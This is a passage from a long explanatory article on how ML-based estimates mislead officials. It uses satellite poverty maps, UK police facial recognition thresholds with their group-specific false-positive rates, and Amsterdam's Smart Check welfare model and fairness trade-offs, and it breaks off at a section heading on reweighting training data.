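Averaging calibrated probabilities gave the right total but shrank the differences. The Rogan-Gladen correction, also called the adjusted count in machine learning, made them far too large. For the value "concern for others", it turned a difference of 10.2 points between manifestos and news into 30.4. The correction assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on both kinds of text, but it wrongly flagged 8.1% of the manifesto sentences without this value and only 2.8% of the news sentences without it. The extra false positives in manifestos had already widened the gap, and the correction widened it further. A related correction inflated differences 3.9-fold.

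Matched thresholds kept the differences between manifestos and news at about the right size only because two errors cancelled out, and Yeste and Rosso warn that this may not happen with other texts. They also tried labels from Gemma-2-9B, a small language model from 2024. It assigned the value of excitement and novelty more often to news, whereas the experts had assigned it more often to manifestos. That result is weak evidence about newer models, but an agency cannot rule out such a reversal without labelled data from both groups it is comparing.

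### Official counts of knife crime and crops

Official statisticians have faced the same problem. Police in England and Wales used to rely largely on staff remembering to mark crime records that involved a knife. The Office for National Statistics describes a Home Office tool that now searches the text of those records. The tool uses fixed rules and a dictionary, not machine learning, but it sorts cases as a model would. Besides accepting clear cases and rejecting others, it has a third category for doubtful ones, which it sends to the police to read.

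In the first 12 police forces, the tool accepted 66% of candidate records, rejected 13% and sent 21% for review. The police confirmed a knife or sharp instrument in about half of the records they reviewed, so the published count includes about 77 of every 100 candidates. It would have included 87 if the tool had accepted all the records it sent for review, and 66 if it had rejected them. Home Office statisticians checked the tool's own decisions and agreed with 98% of the acceptances and 99% of the rejections, which suggests that the count is too high by only about one record in 100. The checks do not cover offences whose records contain no word such as "knife" or "stab", because those records never become candidates.

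The figure mattered to policy because the government had made reducing knife crime a priority. In *Knife-Enabled Crime Statistics for England and Wales*, a letter from the UK's statistics regulator, Pont found that the tool had made the figures more accurate, but criticized the published method for mentioning limitations and uncertainty only briefly. According to the Home Office's *Police recorded knife enabled robbery offences methodology note*, the tool was still used to help produce robbery figures for five police forces in 2026.

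American crop statistics combine a model with a survey. The US Department of Agriculture's statistics service, NASS, publishes a satellite map that assigns a crop to each pixel. NASS warns users that adding up the pixels gives a biased area, usually too small. In an example from Zakzeski, farmers report 220 acres of corn on a plot where the pixels add up to 180. To correct for this, NASS visits a sample of areas each June, measures how pixel counts relate to what farmers report, and uses this to adjust the map. Boryan (2016) notes that combining the map and the survey gives smaller errors than the survey alone.

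### Why poor places look less poor on a map

Many governments and aid agencies have few recent surveys of household wealth, so researchers train models to estimate wealth from satellite images. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) lists Togo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi among the countries where maps of these estimates have helped direct aid.

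These models predict a quantity, so they have no threshold, and developers usually train them to minimise the average squared error. Suppose 100 villages look identical from above but differ in wealth. The single prediction with the lowest squared error is their average wealth. The model therefore overestimates the wealth of the poorest villages and underestimates that of the richest, and the map varies less than true wealth does.

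The usual measure of such a model is R², the share of the variation in true wealth that the model explains. If the predictions have the smallest possible squared error, their variance is R² times the variance of true wealth. Suppose wealth is normally distributed, R² is 0.7 and 10% of places are below the poverty line.

1. The line is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean of true wealth.
2. The standard deviation of the predictions is √0.7, or 0.84 times the true one.
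3. Measured in the predictions' own standard deviations, the line is 1.28 / 0.84, or 1.53, below the mean.
4. In a normal distribution, 6.3% of values are that low.

The map would therefore show a poverty rate of 6.3% instead of 10%, and only about 45% of the truly poor places would appear as poor. The bias is worse for extreme poverty, where a true rate of 1% would appear as 0.3%. A rate of 50% and the national average wealth would both appear correctly, so an official who checked only the national average would not find the problem.

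*Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) measured this shrinkage with surveys of about 69,000 small areas in 30 African countries. The surveys rate household wealth from 0 to 100 based on possessions and housing. Models trained to minimise squared error had an R² of about 0.75, which is high for this kind of map, but a 10-point difference in true wealth appeared in their predictions as 7.9 points on average.

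Other models were trained with a penalty for being wrong on average about any fifth of the wealth distribution. With this penalty, differences kept 99% of their size, but R² fell to between 0.67 and 0.70. A developer tuning for R² would have rejected these models, even though they almost eliminated the shrinkage.

### Effects on aid and on evaluations

How much the shrinkage matters depends on how a government uses the map. A programme that helps the poorest 20% of places needs only the ranking, and shrinking every prediction by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) judged a map of 13,985 small areas in Sri Lanka by its ranking rather than its average error. The model found 83% of the poorest quarter of areas, compared with 45% for a ranking by brightness at night. The paper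 defined poverty by an index of assets and housing, an imperfect guide that picked out only 17 of the 25 poorest districts according to an official estimate of consumption.

In practice the shrinkage is uneven, so it can change the ranking too. Aiken and colleagues simulated aid programmes for the poorest 20% of places in ten countries. In eight of them, rural areas generally received 1 to 5 percentage points less than they would have with survey data. The models had overestimated rural wealth, partly because their estimates shrank towards the average. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas received 2 to 3 points too much. Wealth depends less on living in a town there, and the models apparently missed poor urban areas because they had learned to associate buildings with wealth.

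Poverty maps of East Africa have a similar problem. Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, found that models overestimated welfare in poor and rural areas and underestimated it in richer, urban ones. Methods that accounted for location improved overall accuracy but helped little where the errors were worst.

If a programme instead helps every place below a fixed line, the size of each error matters. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, built a model of African neighborhoods with an R² of 0.75 and set the poverty line at 20 points out of 100. The model misclassified 20% of the poor neighborhoods as not poor and 13% of the others as poor. These error rates imply that about 35% of the neighborhoods were poor and the model classified about 37% as poor. The total was nearly right, but a fifth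 of the eligible neighborhoods would have received nothing.

Shrinkage also makes programmes look less effective. To evaluate a programme, researchers may compare predicted wealth in places that received it with that in places that didn't. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud write each prediction as k × true wealth + m + noise, where k is the shrinkage factor and m is a constant. If the programme went to places at random and the noise is unrelated to it, the difference between the two groups' average predictions is k times the true effect, because m cancels out. With k at 0.79, a programme that raised wealth by 5 points would appear to raise it by about 4. A government comparing that figure with the cost could cancel a programme that was worth keeping.

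### Stretching the predictions

An agency that knows k and m can undo the shrinkage by subtracting m from each prediction and dividing the result by k. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud estimate both from survey data held out of training, so nobody has to collect new data for each evaluation. In their simulations, uncorrected effects averaged about half their true size, and this correction restored them almost exactly.

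The corrections were also tested on real projects funded by the World Bank and the Chinese government, using effects calculated from survey data as the standard. The average error was 0.69 points without correction and 0.57 with the preferred method, which adjusts each prediction according to how common predictions of that size are. This gain is much smaller than in the simulations, and the method removes only the bias caused by shrinkage.

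Dividing by k corrects a map for evaluating programmes, but it also magnifies the noise. In the example with an R² of 0.7, k is also 0.7, and the corrected predictions vary more than true wealth does. The map would then show a poverty rate of about 14%, compared with 6.3% before the correction and a true rate of 10%. An agency therefore should not count the poor with a map corrected for programme evaluation.

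### Checking a random sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids having to assume a particular pattern of errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), and it is closely related to what survey statisticians call a difference estimator, as *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (2026) notes. The agency takes the model's average prediction for the population and adds its average error on a random sample of cases that staff have checked:

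estimate = average prediction + average of (true value − prediction) in the sample

Suppose the benefits agency checks 1,000 of its 10,000 claims at random. On average, 50 of the 1,000 contain a serious error, and the model has flagged 40 of the 1,000 at the middle threshold. The difference is 1% of the sample, so the agency adds one percentage point to the reported 4% and gets 5%. At the loose threshold, it would subtract 10 points from the reported 15% and also get 5%, so tuning no longer biases the estimate.

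Tuning still affects the estimate's margin of error. If the agency used only the 1,000 checked claims, the margin would be about 1.3 percentage points either way. Adding the model's flags from the middle threshold leaves it at about 1.3, and adding those from the loose threshold widens it to about 2.0. Because the model makes so many mistakes relative to the number of serious errors, it barely helps the agency estimate the total.

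Better predictions can save fieldwork. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how much of the Amazon rainforest was lost between 2000 and 2015, using satellite predictions and 1,596 reliably labelled plots. Treating the predictions as true gave a narrow range that did not contain the correct figure. With prediction-powered inference, which combines predictions with labelled data, they needed 21 labelled plots to show that deforestation had occurred, compared with 35 without the predictions.

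For the labelled data, *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024) uses a simple random sample in which every case has both a true value and a prediction, so claims that investigators chose because they looked suspicious would not qualify. The model must also not have been trained on these labels, since its errors on them would be unusually small. If labels are too scarce to set some aside, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a method that uses the same labelled data for training and for the correction.

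Comparing groups requires labels from each one. In Yeste and Rosso's study, prediction-powered inference with about 58 labelled documents per language found 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for counts with matched thresholds. With about 22 documents per language, it still did better on the clear differences, but with about six it did worse than the counts. A different team labelled each language, so some of the differences the method found may reflect the teams' labelling habits.

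Labels are the expensive part of making a poverty map. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud estimated that the African surveys that supply them cost millions of dollars, and thought cuts to American aid made new surveys unlikely. In their test on aid projects, prediction-powered inference with new labels for 10% of the data had an average error of 0.73 points, slightly worse than with no correction. It beat their own method only when it had more labels.

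Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues propose using surveys only where the map is too uncertain. Their procedure withholds aid from neighborhoods that are very probably above the poverty line, gives it to those that are very probably below, and surveys the rest. The government decides in advance what share of eligible neighborhoods it is willing to miss. In simulations covering 17 countries, the procedure delivered more aid per eligible neighborhood than surveying every neighborhood or dividing the money among all of them. The limit on missed neighborhoods holds on average, but not necessarily for every region or group. It also depends on a small, recent survey of the places where the program will operate.

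## Who bears the errors that an overall score averages away?

At the middle threshold, the benefits model wrongly flags 180 of the 9,500 sound claims, or 1.9%. Suppose that 1,900 of the sound claims come from a minority and the other 7,600 from the rest of the population. If 108 of the false positives are minority claims and the other 72 are not, the false positive rate is 5.7% for the minority and 0.95% for everyone else. Among people with sound claims, minority claimants are then six times as likely as others to be investigated needlessly.

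The overall figures give no hint of this, because they depend only on the total.

| False positives, minority | False positives, others | Rate, minority | Rate, others | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 144 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 108 | 72 | 5.7% | 0.95% | 1.9% |
| 180 | 0 | 9.5% | 0% | 1.9% |

Accuracy is 95.4% and precision is 55% in every row. The overall rate of wrongly flagged sound claims is an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by how many sound claims each group has, so the minority's rate gets only a fifth of the weight. A smaller group can have an even higher rate without changing the overall one. If the minority had only 190 sound claims, the model could wrongly flag 180 of them, or 95%, and the overall rate would still be 1.9%.

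Tuning can favour a model that puts more of its errors on a minority. Suppose two versions of the model find the same 220 faulty claims. The first wrongly flags 36 minority claimants and 144 others, while the second wrongly flags 108 minority claimants and 71 others. The second makes one fewer mistake, so it has slightly higher accuracy, precision and F1, and a developer tuning for any of these would choose it.

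An agency can compare error rates between groups only if it knows which group each person belongs to. British police chiefs had these rates for the software that searches their national database of faces, and had to decide what to do about them.

### How the police search for a face

A government factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), lists three uses: searches of existing images after an event, live cameras, and checks that an officer starts on the spot. Police use the Police National Database for the first. It holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody, and police run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

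A search starts with a probe image, which is a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone. The software, made by Cognitec, compares the probe with the stored photographs and scores each one for similarity. This score is not a probability, so 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two photographs show the same person. The police receive a list of the highest-scoring photographs above the threshold. A trained operator looks through them and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer.

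A false positive harms someone who was once in custody and looks like the person in the probe image, and who may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with.

### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the software. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results for 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The volunteers' pictures included custody-style portraits, phone and camera photographs, and selfies. The laboratory used these to search about 180,000 reference images. Nearly all the reference images were real custody photographs, and they showed equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

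In 3,513 searches, the reference images included another photograph of the volunteer. The hit rate, a form of recall, is the share of these searches that returned the right photograph. In another 3,914 searches, the laboratory left the volunteer's photograph out of the reference images, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one photograph above the threshold.

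| Threshold | Hit rate, all | Hit rate, Black women | Hit rate, White men | False positive rate, all | False positive rate, Black women | False positive rate, White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91.9% | 90.1% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.8 | 99.0% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.7 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

At 0.8, the software found the right person almost every time in every group, but its false positive rate varied widely between groups. Searches for Black women who were not in the database returned somebody else 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0% for White men. The 5.5% rate for Black people as a whole is an average of the rates for women and men. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

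The group figures are less precise than the overall one. The laboratory had 60 Black women among its volunteers, and based on the standard error it gives, their rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 5% to 15%. Even 5% is well above the 0.04% rate for White people.

At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the hit rate varied more between groups, from 83.0% for Black men to 99.0% for Asian men. Missed matches mainly harm the victims of crimes that the police then fail to solve. The best compromise in the laboratory's data may be a setting between 0.8 and 0.9. At 0.85, the hit rate was 97.4%, and the false positive rate was 0.2% overall and 1.2% for Black women. Compared with 0.8, the police would miss 1.6 more true matches in every 100 searches for people in the database, but would avoid nearly nine in ten of the false positives for Black women.

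### A smaller problem with a larger ratio

Raising the threshold reduced false positives for every group, but by a larger proportion in groups that had few to begin with. The laboratory found that the relative imbalance between groups therefore grew. A comparison of Black and White women shows how much the relative gap can differ from the absolute gap.

| Threshold | Black women | White women | Difference | Ratio |
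|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 56.7 points | 5 |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 35.3 points | 12 |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.8 points | about 100 |

The rate for Black women fell by a factor of seven between the first row and the last, but an official who tracked only the ratio would conclude that the system had become twenty times less fair.

The ratio of 100 is also very uncertain. The standard error for White women at 0.8 is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that all the false positives came from photographs of one woman. One more or one fewer such result would change the ratio greatly but would hardly affect the difference of 9.8 points.

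Ratios for the newest systems raise the same problem. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, cites research on the best-performing system as of March 2025. The system's false positive rate for women from West Africa older than 65 was 358 times its rate for men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50. Without the two rates, a reader cannot tell whether the women were falsely matched in one search in three or one in a million.

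### Whom the police are looking for

The laboratory's overall rate comes from a nearly balanced set of volunteers, but the people the police search for are not balanced in this way. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, so who bears the errors depends partly on whose pictures the police submit.

To show the effect, the laboratory reweighted its results to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in England and Wales. The table compares each group's share of those arrests with its share of the wrong people who appeared at the top of the list at a threshold of 0.7.

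| Group | Share of searches, if they match arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

When each group was searched equally often, Black women made up 37% of the wrong top candidates and White men 4%. When the mix of searches followed the arrest figures, White men became the largest group among the wrong top candidates. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the probe images can matter more than the algorithm's bias. Asian men and Black women still appeared among the wrong candidates far more often than their share of searches would suggest.

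The reweighting also lowered the overall rate. At this threshold, 34% of searches for people not in the database returned someone with the balanced set, compared with 13% with the arrest mix. At 0.8, applying the arrest shares to the laboratory's group rates lowers the overall rate from 2.7% to about 0.5%. Police could therefore truthfully publish a much lower overall error rate while the rate for Black women remained at 9.9%.

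Whose faces are searched depends on policing as well as software. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) links to South Wales figures on the checks that officers start on the spot. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of the people officers selected in 2025, compared with about 7% of the local population.

### The threshold that lasted a month

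In September 2024, UK police chiefs learned from a laboratory review that their facial recognition software more often suggested wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The public learned of the bias more than a year after the chiefs did, when *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) described the council's internal documents.

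It reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The documents record that the share of searches producing a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and describe "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

A fall of three quarters is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's figures, in which raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the hit rate by only about 7 percentage points. The council has not published the two thresholds it used or how many of the potential matches were correct, so any explanation is an inference.

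Most of the lost leads may have been false. Suppose the higher threshold worked as 0.9 did in the laboratory, with a hit rate of 91.9% and no false positives.

1. If 14% of searches returned someone, and all of them were true matches, then 14 / 0.919, or about 15%, of the people the police were looking for were in the database.
2. At the lower threshold, true matches could then account for at most 15 of every 100 searches.
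3. The other 41 of the 56 searches with a potential match must have returned only wrong people.

On this reading, in every 100 searches the higher threshold removed about 41 false leads and lost about one true match. For this to be right, the lower threshold would need a false positive rate of 48% (41 of the 85 searches for people not in the database), which is higher than the laboratory found even at 0.7. That rate is plausible because the real database is about 100 times the size of the laboratory's, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

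The higher threshold may instead have discarded correct matches. The laboratory's photographs were sharp and showed the whole face, while the police often have only a frame from a security camera. A poor picture of the right person may score well below 0.9. If all 56 potential matches had been correct, raising the threshold would have lost 42 of them. The laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality, so the police may need to adjust the threshold.

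Both effects probably contributed to the fall from 56% to 14%, but the count cannot separate them because it includes both right and wrong matches. A force that judged its software by this count would always prefer a lower threshold. The useful comparison would be the number of leads officers confirmed at each setting.

If the first explanation is closer to the truth, restoring the old threshold made sense only if missing a true match is nearly 40 times as bad as receiving a false lead. Someone could defend that ratio if officers dismiss most false leads at a glance, but it is much harder to defend if a false lead often brings police to an innocent person's door. The lower threshold also harms mostly different people from those it helps. More true matches help victims of crime in general, while false matches fall disproportionately on women, young people and ethnic minorities.

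### "Over 99%"

When the government published the laboratory's results in December 2025, its *Summary* stated that the software would return the correct person "in over 99% of searches" if that person was in the database. The figure applies to the setting the police use, which neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would disclose to Wilding and Boffey. On bias, the document mentions only "a limited set of circumstances" in which the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups. It gives no false positive rate, overall or for any group.

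The operating threshold can still be roughly estimated from the official figure of over 99%. In the laboratory's tests, the hit rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, 99.0% at 0.8 and 99.5% at 0.75. If the official figure comes from those tests, the operating threshold is probably about 0.8 or lower, and the false positive rate for Black women would then be about 10% or higher.

The hit rate also leaves out every search for a person who is not in the database, and the laboratory measured false positives in these searches. If the first explanation of the 2024 figures is right, such searches make up about 85% of the total. A system can have a hit rate of over 99% and still make almost any number of wrong suggestions, because lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the number of wrong suggestions.

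The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only in the week before publication. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### Officers as a safeguard

The government's main reply is that the software only suggests candidates. An operator and an investigating officer must each look at a match, and the police must find other evidence before they act on it. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

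This argument is serious because the laboratory tested only the software, not what happens after an officer reviews the list. If officers rejected every wrong face, a false positive rate of 10% would waste their time but harm nobody else. The absence of reported arrests is consistent with officers catching these errors, although Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a wrong match.

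The reply depends on officers doing the checks, so the government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces, to look into it. A year earlier, in 2025, the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition and to search the available images before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

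Its findings of November 2026 were much more critical. Some investigators did not know that search results "were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Guardian coverage quoted by Bot Mutiny. Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a potential match. In a small number of cases, officers "relied too heavily" on the results and took inappropriate action. The inspectors found that officers had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. They also found custody photographs that forces should have deleted, which expose the people in them to false matches.

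CaraComp also reports that forces do not always record their use of the software, which makes the lack of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring. If nobody logged the search that first made someone a suspect, a later review may not connect the arrest with the software. The inspectors found that the safeguard fails at least sometimes, while the software remains more likely to flag ethnic minority people wrongly. They described the cases of over-reliance as few and did not find that wrongful arrests were common.

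Even a small failure rate matters when police run so many searches. They ran 291,341 searches of this kind in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, or about 216,000, returned at least one possible match, according to the inspection figures that CaraComp cites. If officers pursued the wrong person after one in a thousand of those matches, they would wrongly pursue about 216 people a year.

Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, responded that the police remained committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately. He welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

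### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a different algorithm and in 2025 expected police to begin using it in 2026, but as of November 2026 they were still waiting. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias" and available for forces to roll out from 2027.

The earlier official description was more careful. It stated that police can use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old algorithm also had such settings for false positives. At 0.85, the laboratory judged that the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and at 0.9 there were no false positives. The old algorithm's bias became a problem in practice because police used a lower setting. The new algorithm's benefit will therefore depend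 on how many true matches it finds at its fair settings, and on whether forces keep to those settings when the number of leads falls.

A difference that is not statistically significant can still be real. At a threshold of 0.85, the old algorithm had a false positive rate of 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for White women. With only 60 Black women in the test, chance could explain a gap of that size. If the gap is real, 10,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database would produce 120 false leads, and the same number of searches for White women would produce almost none. Under the laboratory's criteria, a system counts as equitable if the differences are not statistically significant, so a system with a real gap could pass a test with few volunteers and fail a larger one.

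### Live cameras

The Metropolitan Police also use live cameras, which compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The passer-by bears the error of a false positive, and the police may stop them within minutes. Wilding and Boffey report on Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime who was bringing a legal case against the force in 2025. Thompson was not arrested after a wrong match, but he reported spending 30 minutes proving his identity to officers.

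The live system uses a different algorithm, NEC NeoFace, which the laboratory tested in 2022 with the same volunteers. Similarity scores depend on the algorithm, so a threshold of 0.8 is not equally strict on the national database and on a live camera. Comparing the two systems requires their hit rates and false positive rates for each group at the settings the police use.

Live cameras need a much lower false positive rate, because almost no one who walks past is on the list. In a five-month trial in Western Australia, cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and the police made 122 arrests. A false positive rate of 2.7%, the laboratory's overall figure for the British database at 0.8, would have produced about 37,000 false alerts, but the police reported nine. Bot Mutiny notes that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate. Nine errors amount to one for every 153,000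 faces scanned or one for every 14 arrests, depending on the denominator.

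## Why can a model pass accuracy and fairness tests and still fail in use?

Developers often test a model on cases that an agency has already investigated, where errors are much more common than in the agency's caseload as a whole. Suppose half the test cases contain an error, and the model has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%. In 1,000 test cases, it flags 350 of the 500 faulty ones and 150 of the 500 sound ones, for a precision of 70%. The agency then runs it on new claims, of which only 5% contain an error. In 1,000 of these, the model flags 35 of the 50 faulty claims and 285 of the 950 sound ones. Its precision falls to 11%, even though its recall, false positive rate and accuracy (70%) are unchanged.

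The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds that a flag is correct = odds before the flag × (recall / false positive rate)

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calls the last term the likelihood ratio. This model's ratio is 2.3, but Pollanen calculates that at a base rate of 5%, a model needs a ratio of 19 for even half its flags to be correct. Pollanen studies the tools American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested for a violent crime before trial, which happens to 2% to 5% of defendants in most places, and estimates that current tools have ratios of about 2 to 6. With a ratio of 6 and a base rate of 5%, 24% of flags would be correct.

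### Scores from a different population

A change in base rate also makes the scores misleading. Suppose a developer trains and calibrates a model on data in which half the cases are positive, and the agency flags everyone who scores above 0.56. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 (0.56 / 0.44). If only 7% of new cases are positive, and positive and negative cases otherwise look as they did in training, the correct odds are 1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93), or 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%.

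An official who takes a score of 0.56 to mean "more likely than not" would therefore investigate some people with a 9% chance of having made an error. To flag only people whose real probability is above 56%, the agency would have to raise the threshold to 0.94.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

The figures of 0.56 and 7% come from Amsterdam, which in 2019 began designing a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers there review every application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

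Amsterdam gave investigative journalists unusual access to its welfare fraud algorithm. Their audit, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, reports that officials wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those they investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the purpose was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

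Smart Check scored each application using 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. There, one employee would check whether the application merited investigation before another started investigating, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register.

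The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work. Neither figure is the true base rate, because caseworkers had never investigated the applications that looked sound to them. But the gap between them suggests that the model's scores were too high for the population it would screen. The city also admitted that staff applied the label subjectively.

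### Which group was worse off?

To treat groups equally, the city wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of all people in each group. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the applicant, so groups should bear this burden equally. They also considered equalising the share of each group's flags that were wrong, but thought this measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups.

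They then ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly investigated women and Dutch nationals more often.

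Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants are worse off on three of the four measures. The exception is the share of flags that are wrong, which is higher for Dutch applicants.

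### Why the measures conflict

In a group of N people with a base rate of p, a model produces recall × p × N true positives and false positive rate × (1 − p) × N false positives. There are also (1 − precision) / precision false positives for every true positive, which follows from the definition of precision. Therefore

false positive rate × (1 − p) = recall × p × (1 − precision) / precision

and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

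false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. The company behind the tool replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups.

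Both findings can be true because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the White defendants. The first term of the identity, p / (1 − p), is therefore 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for White defendants. If precision and recall are the same for both groups, the false positive rate must be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a model can have equal precision, recall and false positive rates across groups only if the groups have the same base rate or the model makes no mistakes. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a broader result, that when base rates differ, a model can have at most one of equal flag rates, equal error rates and calibration.

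The Amsterdam figures imply the base rates. The model wrongly flagged 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of those with sound applications, so 53% of Dutch applicants had sound applications and 47% did not. The same calculation gives a base rate of 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Recall comes to 44% for Dutch applicants and 59% for the others. The identity then gives these false positive rates:

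- Dutch: 0.887 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 25.8%
- Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 43.9%

They necessarily match the published rates, apart from rounding, but the separate terms also show where the gap comes from. The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants was 1.7 times the rate for Dutch applicants. The difference in base rates alone would have made it 1.67 times as high. Higher recall for non-Dutch applicants raised the ratio by a third, and higher precision lowered it by about a quarter.

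These base rates depend on the judgement of city staff. If staff were quicker to call a non-Dutch application worth investigating, part of the difference between 47% and 60% comes from their bias, which the identity cannot show.

Suppose the city had instead achieved equal error rates, with a recall of 52.5% and a false positive rate of 35% for both groups. With each group's base rate unchanged, 43% of flags on Dutch applicants and 31% of flags on non-Dutch applicants would be wrong. The model would wrongly flag 18.5% of all Dutch applicants and 14.1% of all non-Dutch applicants. By the city's measure, this model would be biased against the Dutch, even though people with sound applications would have the same 35% chance of being flagged in both groups.

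Satisfying the city's measure has the opposite drawback. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, then among applicants with sound applications, it would flag 34% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. The city's measure divides the number of wrongly flagged applicants by everyone in the group, so it allows a higher false positive rate in a group with a smaller share of sound applications.

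*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing a fairness measure based on what a flag leads to. Equal false positive rates may matter most if a flag can put someone in detention, while equal rates of missed cases may matter most if it only prompts a second look. A Smart Check flag first prompted a second look, but it could eventually lead to an official visiting the applicant's home.

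The identity rules out equality between groups on every measure at once, but it doesn't support Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. A model that is better at distinguishing faulty applications from sound ones can narrow several gaps together.

### Reweighting the training data

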